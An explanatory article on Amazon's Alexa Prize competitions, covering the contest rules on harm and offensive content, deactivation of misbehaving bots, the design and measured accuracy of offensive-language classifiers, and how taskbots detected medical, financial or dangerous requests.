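# Safety rules for Alexa Prize bots: offensive content, sensitive topics and dangerous tasks

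## What the Alexa Prize was and what Amazon required of the bots

The Alexa Prize was a series of university competitions in which student teams built conversational programs for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The first, which Amazon announced on September 26, 2016, was for socialbots, which hold open-ended conversations on popular topics such as sports, politics and films. The goal was a conversation that stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes and earned a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Amazon later added a contest for taskbots, which guide a user through a recipe or a do-it-yourself project. It gave the teams free computing, engineering advice and funding, which by 2022 included a $250,000 grant to each team's university. The contests needed rules of conduct because Amazon also opened the bots to Alexa users in the United States.

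*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) is Amazon's own account of the first contest, in which fifteen socialbots went live. Amazon converted the user's speech to text. The student team's software then worked out what the user meant, found or generated possible replies, and picked one, which Amazon converted to speech in Alexa's voice.

Users who said "Alexa, let's chat" heard a short announcement and then reached one of the competing bots without knowing which team had built it. In 2017 the bots opened with a standard greeting that gave no team name, because Amazon wanted ratings free of any bias for or against a university. When the user said "stop", Alexa asked for a rating and offered a chance to leave spoken comments for the team. Under Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for 2022–23, Alexa could name the team once the user had given a rating from 1 to 5. Taskbots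 worked in much the same way. Users said "Alexa, let's work together" and rated how satisfied they were with the help. In a third contest, the SimBot Challenge of 2021–23, users steered a simulated robot through tasks in a virtual home or workplace. Amazon's *SimBot Challenge Rules* contain the same clauses on harm, prior clearance and personal data as the rules for the other two contests.

Ratings helped decide which socialbots reached the final. In 2017, the two best-rated bots advanced and Amazon picked a third (*Announcing the 2017 Alexa Prize Finalists*, 2017). In 2020, three of the five finalists advanced automatically on their average ratings (*Five Alexa Prize finalists announced*, 2020). For 2023, Amazon again reserved two places for the best-rated bots and chose up to three more itself. Judges scored the bots at the final.

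### The official rules

Each contest had its own official rules, the published terms that every team accepted by entering. The socialbot rules quoted here govern the fifth socialbot contest, from November 2022 to August 2023. Amazon's *TaskBot Challenge Rules* govern the second taskbot contest, from January to September 2023. Official rules existed earlier too (Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Application Period Now Open* directed applicants to them), but a clause from 2022 doesn't show what bound a team in 2017. Most of what is known about the early years comes from papers by Amazon staff, which describe practice and advice rather than contract terms.

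Amazon required the students' socialbots to meet, at a minimum, the terms for all Alexa skills, its name for voice apps that outside developers publish. These terms include Amazon's content guidelines.

The clause on harm has the harshest wording. Amazon, the sponsor, would disqualify a bot that caused "any harm, as determined by Sponsor in its sole discretion". The clause doesn't define harm or require it to be serious or repeated. Read literally, it allowed Amazon to disqualify a bot for one hurtful remark, though Amazon could also decide that the remark had caused no harm.

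Teams also had to get Amazon's approval for "questionable or controversial designs or content" before putting them into a bot. This rule is workable for material that students write in advance, such as a scripted exchange about an election, but much harder to apply to replies that a model composes or retrieves during a conversation, because the team can submit only the system's design beforehand.

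Teams could connect a bot to outside services while it ran, provided they passed no user conversations to third parties. Another clause barred bots from asking users for personal data, but it is hard to tell how strictly Amazon interpreted it. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018), an article by Amazon staff about the first contest, presents as a good example an exchange in which the bot invites the user to give a name and the user chooses "Mr. Pickles". A name is personal data by most definitions, but asking for one is also a common way to start a friendly conversation.

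The rules mention offensive responses only as something Amazon might prohibit. Amazon reserved the power to impose requirements that would keep the bots focused on research and give customers a positive experience, such as limits on repetitive exchanges (one joke or quiz question after another, for example) and prohibitions on offensive responses. The clause does not define what counts as offensive. For breaches, Amazon could suspend the bot temporarily, disregard the ratings from the conversations involved, or disqualify the team. It could also stop paying the rest of the university's grant if a team did not follow the rules.

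The document repeatedly gives Amazon "sole discretion". Amazon could add rules during the contest, set the penalty for breaking them, decide how many users each bot received, and choose finalists beyond the two best-rated. Entrants agreed that its decisions, including its interpretation of the rules, were final. This discretion let Amazon react quickly to unforeseen failures, but it also makes the document a poor guide to how Amazon would treat a particular reply from a bot.

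Taskbot teams accepted nearly all of these terms and one more. Each taskbot had to check that a request fell within cooking or do-it-yourself work. It also had to refuse any task that "could cause harm to users or their property" and end the interaction when a user asked for one. Amazon could audit the bots for compliance. This duty is firm, unlike the optional ban on offensive replies, but its threshold is very low, since even frying or climbing a ladder could harm a user. Read literally, the clause would exclude a good part of both permitted subjects, so teams had to decide for themselves which risks were ordinary. The clause covers only users and their property, which leaves neighbours and bystanders to the general clause on harm.

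The instruction to stop is not quite clear either. Elsewhere, the same rules let a taskbot assist or decline, and let the user keep talking until they end the interaction. A team could reasonably have read "stop" as closing the session or as dropping the task. Both differ from redirection, the usual method of the 2017 socialbots, which answered an unwelcome remark by proposing another topic.

### The gates before public release

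In both kinds of contest, a bot went through several stages in the same order before the public could use it. These are the planned starting dates for 2023 and the conditions for entering each stage.

| Stage | Socialbots | Taskbots | Condition for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | January 30 | March 13 | The team submits its bot on time |
| Trial by Amazon employees | February 13 | March 28 | The bot passes certification |
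| Public release | March 6 | May 2 | The bot meets any criteria that Amazon sets |
| Semifinals | May 8 | June 13 | The bot meets any further criteria that Amazon sets |

During certification, Amazon reviewed the bot before anyone outside the team could use it, and teams had to revise their work in response to Amazon's comments. The criteria for the last two stages could include a minimum average rating, minimum uptime, and the ability to filter offensive content. Amazon could keep a bot in the employee trial until it met these criteria, and could require it to keep meeting them to remain available to the public.

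Filtering is thus a named criterion at two points, which makes it easier to test than most of the conduct rules. But the rules state only that Amazon "may" impose such criteria, and they give no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how good a filter had to be. Amazon could also pick finalists that had not been semifinalists, so a socialbot that fell short of the semifinal criteria could in principle still have reached the final. The taskbot rules contain the same exception.

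Amazon had used this sequence before 2023. In 2017 the bots went through certification and a trial among employees before the public launch on May 8. In 2018 employees could use the bots from April 10 and the public from May 16, and the semifinals began on July 2.

### Monitoring and deactivation

Enforcement is best documented for the first contest. Ram and colleagues report that before the 2017 launch, Amazon gave the teams detailed report cards on early conversations. These graded coherence and engagement, how a bot dealt with profanity, controversial remarks and other inappropriate talk, and whether it kept both the user and the team anonymous. Amazon also supplied a fixed list of offensive words for blocking text, encouraged teams to clean their training data, and set limits on topics. If a user brought up sex, for example, the bot was to suggest another topic. This account comes entirely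 from the paper, and how far these measures bound the teams by contract is unknown.

Once the bots were live, an automatic system watched their replies. The steps after a profane or offensive reply were these:

1. Amazon deactivated the bot, so that new users no longer reached it.
2. The system notified the team and sent reminders.
3. The team fixed the problem and reactivated the bot itself.
4. The bot returned to the public no sooner than six hours after going offline.

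The same machinery removed bots that had crashed or stopped responding. Amazon in effect treated an offensive reply as an outage, which let it take a bot offline quickly, without waiting for a committee to meet. But the first version of the monitor relied on a word list, so it would have missed some offensive replies without offensive words. Ram and colleagues describe offensive replies as infrequent but give no count.

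A six-hour deactivation was also a light penalty. The 2017 semifinals lasted from July 1 to August 15, so one deactivation took up about half a percent of the period. The bots with the best average ratings reached the final, and time offline did not lower an average. The team did lose some working hours and conversations it needed for improving the bot. The 2022–23 rules allowed harsher penalties, since Amazon could discard ratings or disqualify the team, but the rules alone don't show that it did either.

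From 2018 Amazon also tried to make it easier for teams to build well-behaved bots. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes CoBot, a Python toolkit that handled much of the engineering behind a socialbot. It stored the state of each conversation, ran large models on Amazon's servers and coped with surges of users. New teams had a basic bot working in weeks, while the 2017 teams had needed months. CoBot also connected teams to ready-made models that identified the topic of a remark or its function (such as a question or an opinion), answered questions, judged the quality of replies and detected sensitive content. Amazon used "sensitive content" as a broad label for profanity, hate, sexual or violent language, and remarks that offend because of their context. Several teams used the sensitive-content detector, and at least two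 trained their own. Student teams therefore no longer had to start with only a list of offensive words, but CoBot did not guarantee that every bot had the same protection.

### Whether ratings rewarded safe conduct

In 2017 users rated how they felt about speaking with the same socialbot again. This is a reasonable measure of enjoyment, but it reflects a bot's conduct only where conduct affects enjoyment. A user whom the bot insults will probably give it one star, while a user who wants crude jokes may give a low rating to a bot that declines to tell them. No published breakdown of the ratings shows which effect was larger.

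According to Ram and colleagues, Amazon sent more users to bots with higher ratings during the early feedback phase of the 2017 contest, so a good score brought a team more data as well as a better standing. In the semifinals, all bots received equal traffic. Ram and colleagues also found that work on the user's experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains. CoBot later made this kind of tuning easier by letting teams run two versions of a bot side by side and compare their scores.

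Several teams responded by adding games and quizzes, and Khatri and colleagues report significant increases in ratings and conversation length among some groups of users. Amazon objected that a quiz is not necessarily a conversation and did nothing for the research the contest was meant to advance. Its staff guided teams to remove the games and kept games out of the final round. The episode shows that students found features that users liked and the sponsor did not want, and that those features would have stayed if ratings alone had decided. It is not evidence that ratings rewarded unsafe replies, since the quizzes hurt no one.

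The bots' conduct counted for little in the rest of the selection. Amazon chose the third finalist in 2017 using ratings of coherence and engagement by more than a thousand employees, a review of the teams' technical papers, and measurements of the conversations. One measurement, the response error rate, counted inappropriate replies together with incorrect and irrelevant ones. The rate was between 20.8% and 28.6% during the semifinals, but it doesn't show how often a bot was offensive. For 2023, Amazon listed relevance, coherence, interestingness, speed and scientific merit as the criteria for its own picks. The corresponding list for taskbots was helpfulness, accuracy, usability and scientific merit. Neither list included safety, so teams had to filter well enough to stay in the contest but had no reason in the published criteria to filter better than that.

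Amazon's power to discard ratings comes closest to fixing the incentive to break rules for higher ratings. In the 2022–23 rules, it applies to both runs of quiz questions and offensive replies, if Amazon chooses to restrict them. Suspending a bot doesn't change its average rating, but discarding ratings from conversations that broke the rules means that high ratings for a forbidden quiz or an obscene joke no longer help the team. Like deactivation, this works only when Amazon detects the violation.

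## Filtering offensive language out of a bot's replies

Most teams in 2018 built their socialbots partly on text strangers had written online. Some bots searched Reddit, a site with thousands of user-run forums called subreddits, for a comment that fitted the user's remark. Other teams trained models on such comments. Ram and colleagues list Reddit, Twitter and film subtitles as the most common sources. These supply the pairs of remark and response that a dialogue model needs, but their tone is often wrong for a voice assistant in someone's home.

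A team could clean the source data before the bot used any of it, and check each candidate reply before the bot spoke it. Ram and colleagues considered both necessary. Cleaning happens in advance, so it can be slow, and a team with millions of comments loses little by throwing out thousands of harmless ones. The check on replies has to finish in the pause before the bot speaks, but it covers everything the bot might say, including news it fetched that morning. It can also take the user's last remark into account, which matters because a harmless phrase such as "Yes, absolutely" can be appalling as an answer to some questions.

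### Word lists and the first classifiers

The simplest filter for either place is a word list. Ram and colleagues found that a broad list flagged many harmless items, while a carefully chosen one missed much of what was offensive. Lengthening the list to catch more insults also blocks more harmless sentences, because some words appear in both. Khatri and colleagues give "ugly" and "devil" as examples in their overview of the 2018 contest.

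*Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) gives further reasons why word lists miss offensive language. People stretch or respell a swear word so that it no longer matches the list. This is mainly a problem when cleaning source data, since forum users spell words however they like. Other offensive remarks contain no bad words, such as sarcasm, a personal attack clear only from the conversation, or a plain statement about a subject that recent events have made painful. A word list misses these in both the source data and the bot's replies.

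In 2017 Amazon also tried classifiers that learn from labelled examples. It sorted bad replies into six overlapping classes: profanity, sexual content, racially offensive content, hate speech, insults and violence. It then trained support vector machines and Bayesian classifiers, two older statistical methods, on short runs of consecutive words. Ram and colleagues published the best results, which covered three of the six classes.

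| Class | Accuracy | Recall | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | above 97% | 90% | 10% |
| Racially offensive replies | 96% | 70% | 30% |
| Insults | 93% | 40% | 60% |

The accuracy figures mean little because Ram and colleagues don't report how common each class was in the test data. If 5% of the examples were insults, a filter that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. (Ram and colleagues may also have meant precision, which researchers usually report alongside recall.) Recall is easier to interpret. It is lower when the offence depends less on particular words, and the insult classifier missed more than half of the insults.

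### Amazon's two-stage method

A better classifier needed far more training data, and no large labelled collection covered everything that Amazon called sensitive. Amazon therefore had software label Reddit comments automatically, starting from a word list. The procedure, as Khatri and colleagues describe it in the detection paper, went like this:

1. Amazon compiled a list of about 800 offensive words covering profanity, hate, sexual content and insults.
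2. For each of more than 5,000 subreddits, it calculated what percentage of all the words were on the list, and ranked the subreddits by the result. The highest score was 9.7%.
3. It trained a first model, called Bootstrap, on comments from the two ends of the ranking. Comments from the 144 subreddits above 1% counted as sensitive, and comments from the 2,802 subreddits below 0.2% counted as non-sensitive.
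4. Separately, it trained a classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had already labelled for a public competition. This classifier gives each comment a probability of being sensitive.
5. From the most sensitive subreddits it took 10 million comments as sensitive examples. Seven million had a probability above 0.8, and the other three million contained a word from the list.
6. From the least sensitive subreddits it took 10 million comments as non-sensitive examples. These had a probability below 0.3 and contained no listed word.
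7. It trained the final model on these 20 million comments, holding back a tenth for tuning and a tenth for testing.

The first model's labels were crude, because even a polite comment counted as sensitive if it came from a forum full of foul language. Steps 5 and 6 improve on this by labeling each comment separately and leaving out most of the doubtful cases.

The final model was a BiLSTM, short for bidirectional long short-term memory network. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, arranged so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. One half of the network goes through the sentence from the first word to the last and updates a running summary at each word, with trained "gates" that control how much of the old summary to keep. The other half does the same from the last word to the first. If $h_f$ and $h_b$ are the two final summaries, the output is

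$$(p_{\text{sensitive}},\ p_{\text{non-sensitive}}) = \text{softmax}(W[h_f; h_b])$$

Here $[h_f; h_b]$ joins the two summaries, the trained matrix $W$ reduces them to two scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. So the probability depends on the whole sentence and its word order, whereas a word list checks each word alone.

A model can outperform the word list and the classifier that labelled its training data, probably in part because a comment with a listed word usually contains other hostile phrasing too. Over millions of comments, the network can learn that phrasing. Using Reddit comments probably helped as well. The Wikipedia comments have a median length of 23 words, against 11 for the Reddit comments and 4 for the socialbot utterances in Amazon's test. Khatri and colleagues suggest that Reddit worked well because it is conversational and topical, like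 the socialbot data.

### How well the filters did

Amazon tested the models on hand-labelled utterances from the 2017 contest, 1,517 of them sensitive and 4,412 not. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published rates for each class. The last two apply the same rates to 10,000 utterances, of which 1% are sensitive.

| Filter | Caught, of 1,517 | False alarms, of 4,412 | Caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
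|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 373 | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Classifier trained on Twitter | 991 | 1,024 | 65 | 2,297 |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 622 | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| First Reddit model (Bootstrap) | 1,296 | 221 | 85 | 495 |
| Final Reddit model | 1,396 | 132 | 92 | 297 |

The word list caught only 24.6% of the sensitive utterances, though it hardly ever flagged a harmless one. The final model caught 92% and raised about 132 false alarms. (The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since its published precision of 90.1% implies about 153.) Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used crude labels. The second stage raised recall from 85.4% to 92% and cut false alarms by 40%.

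The right-hand columns are closer to the conditions for a filter on replies, because a quarter of the test utterances were sensitive, while Ram and colleagues describe offensive replies from the bots as infrequent. If 1% of 10,000 utterances are sensitive, the final model makes 92 correct catches and 297 false alarms, so about three out of four flagged items are harmless. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are now 99 harmless utterances for every sensitive one. A false alarm matters little if the bot has five candidate replies, since it can drop one and use another, but a bot with only one good reply has to change the subject, which needlessly makes the conversation worse.

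The per-class figures are a better guide than the F1 scores in Khatri and colleagues' abstract, which are 95.5% for the final model and 75% for models trained on public data. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. It can be calculated separately for the sensitive and non-sensitive classes and then averaged, but the published scores appear to mix two kinds of average. The final model's 95.5 matches an average weighted by class size, while the 74.0 given for the Wikipedia classifier matches a plain average. With weighted averages, the final model would score about 95.5 and the Wikipedia classifier about 82. With plain averages, they would score about 94 and 74. For the sensitive class alone, the scores are about 91 and 58. The final model scores higher on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on which average is used.

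Accuracy misleads here too: flagging nothing would have scored 74.4%, slightly more than the classifier trained on Twitter.

A more serious problem is that the test utterances look like user speech, though Khatri and colleagues never state whether users or bots produced them. The utterances are very short, their labels have names such as "InsultingIntent" and "SexualIntent", and the examples include "you're stupid" and "tell me something dirty". If so, the 92% recall shows how well the model recognised offensive language from users. A bot's reply is usually longer and may offend through a claim or opinion taken from a forum or news story. The model may have handled such replies well, since its training data came from a forum, but this test didn't measure that. Applying the result to reply filtering would require a new test on labelled bot replies.

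The final model was the only one of the five to flag "Santa Claus is the most elaborate lie ever told", which contains no offensive words but could upset a child who believes in Santa. It also flagged "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel". Khatri and colleagues count this as a success, and suggest that the model had associated the combination of names and "capital" with sensitive discussions. Such associations are a reasonable way to find sensitive topics, but they have little to do with whether a sentence is abusive, and a bot that applied the filter strictly would have trouble answering some geography questions. All five models missed "You've done so well for someone with your education level", which looks like a compliment unless one notices the insulting assumption about the listener.

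The method was also meant to keep up with the news, since forum users argue about events as they happen. But Amazon trained the model on a fixed archive of Reddit comments published in 2015, and Khatri and colleagues mention collecting comments live only as a possibility.

### What the teams built

CoBot included this classifier, but some teams built their own filters. According to the 2018 overview by Khatri and colleagues, Slugbot, Iris and Fantom checked replies for profanity before returning them, and three other teams did more than check for profanity.

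Eve, from Brigham Young University, divided its word list into three tiers: blatantly offensive words, words that often occur near offensive language, and words that might upset a particular user. The bot discussed words in the third tier only with that user's permission. With these tiers, a doubtful word like "devil" doesn't have to be either banned or allowed, but they don't help with an insult made entirely of ordinary words. The approach suited Eve, which already combined hand-written rules with deep learning, as Fulda, Etchart and colleagues describe in *BYU-EVE*.

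The Tartan team, from Carnegie Mellon University, trained a model on Reddit's "controversial" scores, which reflect how evenly users' votes on a comment are split. Reddit supplies these scores for free and in enormous numbers, but they measure disagreement rather than offensiveness. A harsh verdict on a popular film can score as controversial, and a slur may not if everyone in the forum approves of it. The overview gives no results for this filter, so it's hard to know how much this mismatch reduced its accuracy. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that combined script-like replies with retrieved and generated ones. The team could check the scripts by hand, so the main risk came from the retrieved and generated replies.

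The team behind Alana, Heriot-Watt University's bot, labelled candidate replies as appropriate, potentially appropriate or inappropriate, and trained a model on the labels to help choose among them. *Alana v2*, by Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, describes the system as an ensemble of bots, so it normally had several candidates to choose from. The team also trained a separate model to detect abuse by users. Its training data came from Alexa Prize conversations that the team had labelled, which were much closer to live use than Reddit or Wikipedia.

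The clearest example of a filter on replies comes from the fourth contest. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a bot from the University of Southern California that collected candidate replies from several neural models at once. The team dropped CoBot's classifier because it was too sensitive, flagging "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and even "justin you". They replaced it with Detoxify, a free library whose model had been fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia comments that Amazon used in 2018. The paper reports that Detoxify was more accurate on an internal test, but gives no figures. Viola discarded any candidate that scored above a set threshold, and a ranking model chose among the rest. The team had trained the ranking model on more than 50,000 candidates labelled good or bad, which also made it less likely to choose unsuitable replies. Viola also removed profanity from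 the Reddit posts and news that it collected each day.

Viola applied the same threshold to users' remarks, but a stricter threshold for replies than for users would probably have worked better. Wrongly flagging a reply removes only one of several candidates, while wrongly flagging a user's remark makes the bot object to something innocent.

### Replies from neural models

In the first two contests, most replies came from scripts, templates or stored text, which a team could clean in advance. Cleaning text in advance is less effective with a neural model that generates each reply, because the model can combine harmless training sentences into an offensive one or agree with a user's offensive remark. Teams that use such a model have to rely more on checking candidate replies.

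Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* that Amazon gave teams in the third contest, in 2019–20, a reply generator based on GPT and later GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. Amazon had fine-tuned it on more than 10,000 conversations between people that it had collected for the purpose, a much safer source than forum comments. The Athena and DREAM teams saw no benefit from generated replies, but Gunrock and Chirpy Cardinal used them throughout. Gabriel and colleagues say little about filtering the generator's replies.

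By the fourth contest, in 2020–21, teams were calling Amazon's generator more than 100,000 times a day. At the 2018 model's false-alarm rate of 3%, a filter would wrongly reject about 3,000 of every 100,000 harmless replies. Hu, Liu and colleagues confirm in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* that false alarms had become a problem, because Amazon's filter, still a BiLSTM combined with a word list, reacted too strongly to listed words. The word list had raised almost no false alarms in the 2018 test, so either the list or the conversations had changed, or the short test utterances had failed to reveal the weakness.

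Amazon's replacement was RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of English text, which Amazon fine-tuned to recognise offensive language. Amazon first trained it on the Wikipedia comments and ran it on logs of socialbot conversations. It then retrained the model on utterances that human annotators had marked as offensive but the model had missed. Hu and colleagues report a 6% gain in F1 on the Wikipedia test and a "significant boost" on socialbot data, but give no figure for the second. This kind of training targets the remarks that a filter misses, such as veiled insults, provided the annotators notice them. Amazon was still deploying the new model when the paper appeared.

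In the fifth contest, in 2022–23, every team used large language models. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) describes the classifier that Amazon supplied, which could check both users' remarks and bots' replies. It still used keywords, but as a supplement to RoBERTa, a model that reads the whole sentence. A separate keyword check looked for personal information.

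The Alquist team, from the Czech Technical University, measured how often generated replies needed filtering when users were hostile. It had a language model play a toxic user and fed its remarks to several dialogue models, including DialoGPT and BlenderBot. Classifiers flagged 10–20% of the replies as potentially unsafe, and about a third of these flags were wrong. So roughly 7–13% of the replies were unsafe, plus any that the classifiers missed. The rate would presumably be much lower in ordinary conversation, which would raise the share of false alarms, as in the 1% example above. Alquist responded by adding a second, rule-based module to its classifier, and Johnston and colleagues report a significant improvement in F1.

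Some teams hid the delay of a large model by having the bot speak a quick opening while it generated the rest of the reply. This made filtering harder, because a filter could block the rest but not the words already spoken. Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal avoided this problem in part of its conversations. Its team used a large language model in advance to write a graph of more than 2,000 conversational steps. As with the early scripts, people could inspect and correct these steps before any user heard them, but this worked only for conversations the graph covered.

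Language models now do much of this filtering, either fine-tuned as safety classifiers or instructed to judge text. Llama Guard 4, a fine-tuned classifier that Meta released in 2025, labels a user's message or a model's reply as safe or unsafe and gives the type of hazard. In 2025, researchers were still testing how well such classifiers work across languages and cultures.

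## Declining requests for advice and dangerous tasks

A filter for offensive language lets through the question "Is it safe to take ibuprofen when pregnant?" because it is polite. The filter would also let through a politely worded wrong answer. Agichtein, Johnston and colleagues (2023) use this question in *Advancing conversational task assistance* as an example of a request that a taskbot had to decline. To recognise such a request, a bot has to check what the user wants to know or do, and what could happen if the user acts on the reply.

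A bot needs to judge how risky a medical question is as well as recognise its topic, because questions about vitamin C and about an overdose are both medical. Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries*, experimented with classifiers that grade questions by risk. They concluded that software can do this, but urged caution because its errors could be very serious.

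### Advice and political opinions in socialbots

*Genuine2* (2021) describes a socialbot from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid that relied heavily on generative models. Such models usually answer a question about a drug dose fluently, whether or not the answer is right. The team added controls for toxic, misleading and erroneous replies. A bot meant to avoid giving medical, legal or financial advice also has to recognise requests for it before answering.

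One simple way to detect requests the bot should decline is pattern matching, which looks for fixed wording with gaps. A pattern such as "should I take … for …" would catch many questions about medicines, and a team can read it, test it and add another the same day. But it would also catch "should I take an umbrella for the walk" and miss "my head hurts and there's aspirin in the cupboard". The method works better for requests for political opinions, because "what do you think of" followed by a politician's name is a fairly standard way to ask. That pattern also doesn't match factual questions about the same politician, which a bot that is supposed to talk about politics still needs to answer.

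Redirecting the user to a new topic works well enough for politics, where the user misses only the bot's opinion, but it doesn't help someone who describes chest pain. It would be safer for the bot to say briefly that it can't give medical advice and suggest calling a doctor or the emergency services.

It is unclear how far Amazon required socialbots to avoid these subjects. Ram and colleagues report that Amazon had limited the bots' topics since the first contest. Its requirement to clear controversial content in advance could plausibly cover a bot's views on politicians.

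The limits are clearer for taskbots. According to Agichtein and colleagues, taskbots could not give medical, financial or legal advice, and they had to answer a suicidal request with a suicide prevention helpline. In *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), who built Ohio State University's TacoBot for the first taskbot contest, also attribute the ban on professional advice to the competition rules. Amazon's published rules for the second contest don't mention advice in their clause on harmful tasks, so the ban probably came from Alexa's content guidelines, which those rules incorporate, or from instructions to the teams. The teams chose how to detect such requests and, except for the helpline, what to say.

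### Cooking, home improvement or neither

A taskbot first had to check whether a request belonged to one of its two subjects. For the second contest, Amazon supplied a domain classifier, a BERT language model it had fine-tuned on about 145,000 examples from Whole Foods recipes, the how-to site wikiHow and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Agichtein and colleagues report that the classifier was about 99% accurate.

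The 99% figure is weak evidence of safety. About 81% of the examples concerned do-it-yourself work, so always answering "DIY" would have scored about 81%. More importantly, the classifier was meant to have a third output, "general", for everything else, but the examples that Agichtein and colleagues count all come from cooking or DIY. The figure therefore measures how well the model distinguished cooking from DIY, not whether it recognised a question about taxes as neither. TacoBot's own domain classifier also distinguished only cooking from home improvement, so other parts of the bot had to handle unsuitable requests.

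The University of Glasgow's GRILLBot, which won the first contest, combined the domain check with the check for professional advice. Gemmell, Fischer and colleagues, in *GRILLBot*, describe a classifier with six categories: cooking, DIY, medical, financial, legal and undefined. They trained it on Reddit conversations from forums about each subject. It used naive Bayes, an old and very fast method that estimates the probability of a category $c$ from the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the request:

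$$P(c \mid w_1,\dots,w_n) \propto P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c)$$

A word that is common in medical forums and rare in cooking forums makes "medical" more probable. Word order has no effect.

GRILLBot then checked the classifier's confidence by comparing the probabilities with one threshold and their entropy, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, with another. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 1 bit if two categories have 50% each, but about 2.2 bits if one has 50% and the other five have 10% each, although the highest probability is the same. When the classifier was very uncertain, GRILLBot returned "undefined" instead of a guess.

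GRILLBot ran this classifier at the start of the conversation and again when the user asked questions. The second use matters because someone who has picked a soup recipe can still ask about a medicine halfway through. But the classifier gave each request only one label, which is a limitation for requests like a herbal tea for a fever, which is both cooking and medicine. It also had no category for danger, so a request to make fireworks would most likely have been labelled DIY.

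### Classifying harmful requests

*Alexa, Let's Work Together* (Gottardi, Ipek and colleagues, 2022) reports that every team in the first contest built a classifier for harmful requests. The designs ranged from simple patterns to transformer models, the family that includes BERT.

TacoBot used a relatively simple check. It compared each request with a keyword list from Amazon and with more than 10,000 wikiHow article titles that students on the team had labelled by hand. TacoBot ended the session if the task was dangerous, and suggested other tasks if the request needed professional knowledge, especially legal, medical or financial.

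Labelled titles help when no single word is suspicious. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases a toxic gas. A keyword list could block that request only by banning one of the words, which would also block many harmless cleaning jobs, while a student who reads the title can mark that one article as dangerous. Labelled titles are less reliable when users reword them. When Chen and colleagues built TacoBot's search engine, they found that users' requests were usually short paraphrases of the article titles. A search engine can still find the article by matching related words, but a safety rule based on the title's wording may not trigger.

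Removing dangerous articles from the collection prevents the bot from finding dangerous instructions, however a request is worded. *Roll Up Your Sleeves* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of TacoBot that still used a keyword list, both to reject inappropriate requests and to keep dangerous tasks off the screen. In the second contest, the Maruna team from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst used large language models to filter harmful, medical and financial tasks out of its database. Such filtering protects users only while the bot reads from the database.

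Amazon's "Harmful and Unauthorized Task" classifier, also new in the second contest, sorted requests into six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Amazon's example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Legitimate requests | "How to build a closet?" |
| Harmful | Danger to a person or property | "How can I make a gun?" |
| Legal | Any legal aspect | "What is the best way to find a lawyer?" |
| Medical | Any medical aspect | "Is it safe to take ibuprofen when pregnant?" |
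| Financial | Any financial element | "What is long term care insurance?" |
| Suicide | Possible suicidal intentions | Questions from a user who may be at risk |

The categories are broader than a ban on advice requires. They cover questions such as how to find a lawyer or what an insurance product is, which a bot can answer without giving legal advice or recommending a purchase. This hardly matters for a cooking bot, which has no reason to answer either question, but a general assistant with the same categories would turn away many harmless users. Separating suicide from other harm is much more useful, because it lets the bot respond to mentions of suicide with the helpline instead of the refusal it would give someone who asks for a weapon.

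Amazon wrote a few examples for each category and used external sources to expand the set to about 10,000. The classifier's macro-F1 (the unweighted average of its F1 scores across categories) was about 92.7 on examples held back from this set, but 57 on real requests from November 1 to 17, 2022, which Amazon labelled by hand.

Agichtein and colleagues report two of the six category scores that make up the overall 57: 97 for good requests and 67 for financial ones. If all six categories count equally, the other four averaged only about 45. The labelled traffic contained just seven harmful requests, four legal ones and one about suicide. With equal weighting, whether the model recognised the one request about suicide could change the overall score by up to 17 points. Even if the model had caught all seven harmful requests, its true miss rate for such requests could have been as high as a third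 (at 95% confidence). The fall from 92.7 to 57 is therefore good evidence that results on the held-out examples did not predict performance in live use well, but neither score measures how many dangerous requests the model missed.

One remedy is to label far more traffic, but dangerous requests were so rare that a team might have to read many thousands of ordinary ones to find a hundred, unless it searched the logs for likely cases first. Virginia Tech's PLAN-Bot team instead had a large language model write labelled examples and trained a smaller RoBERTa model on them. This method can produce as many examples as a team wants, but it may repeat Amazon's problem if the invented requests don't resemble what people say to Alexa.

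Researchers still treat scope and safety as separate problems. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) has one test for whether a request is beyond a virtual assistant's abilities and another for whether a piece of advice is safe as an answer to the question asked. Refusal tests also still cover professional subjects. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a model that operates a computer for its user, includes the category "High-Risk or Regulated Domains" and gives a formal complaint in legal language as the example.

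### What a wrong decision costs

Three invented requests show how the checks interact.

| Request | Domain | Possible harm | Professional advice | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake a chocolate cake | Cooking | Ordinary kitchen risks | None | Accept |
| Replace a light switch | Home improvement | Electric shock or fire | None of the three banned kinds | Decline |
| Make a honey and lemon drink for a cough | Cooking | Botulism, if a baby drinks it | Medical | Decline as a treatment |

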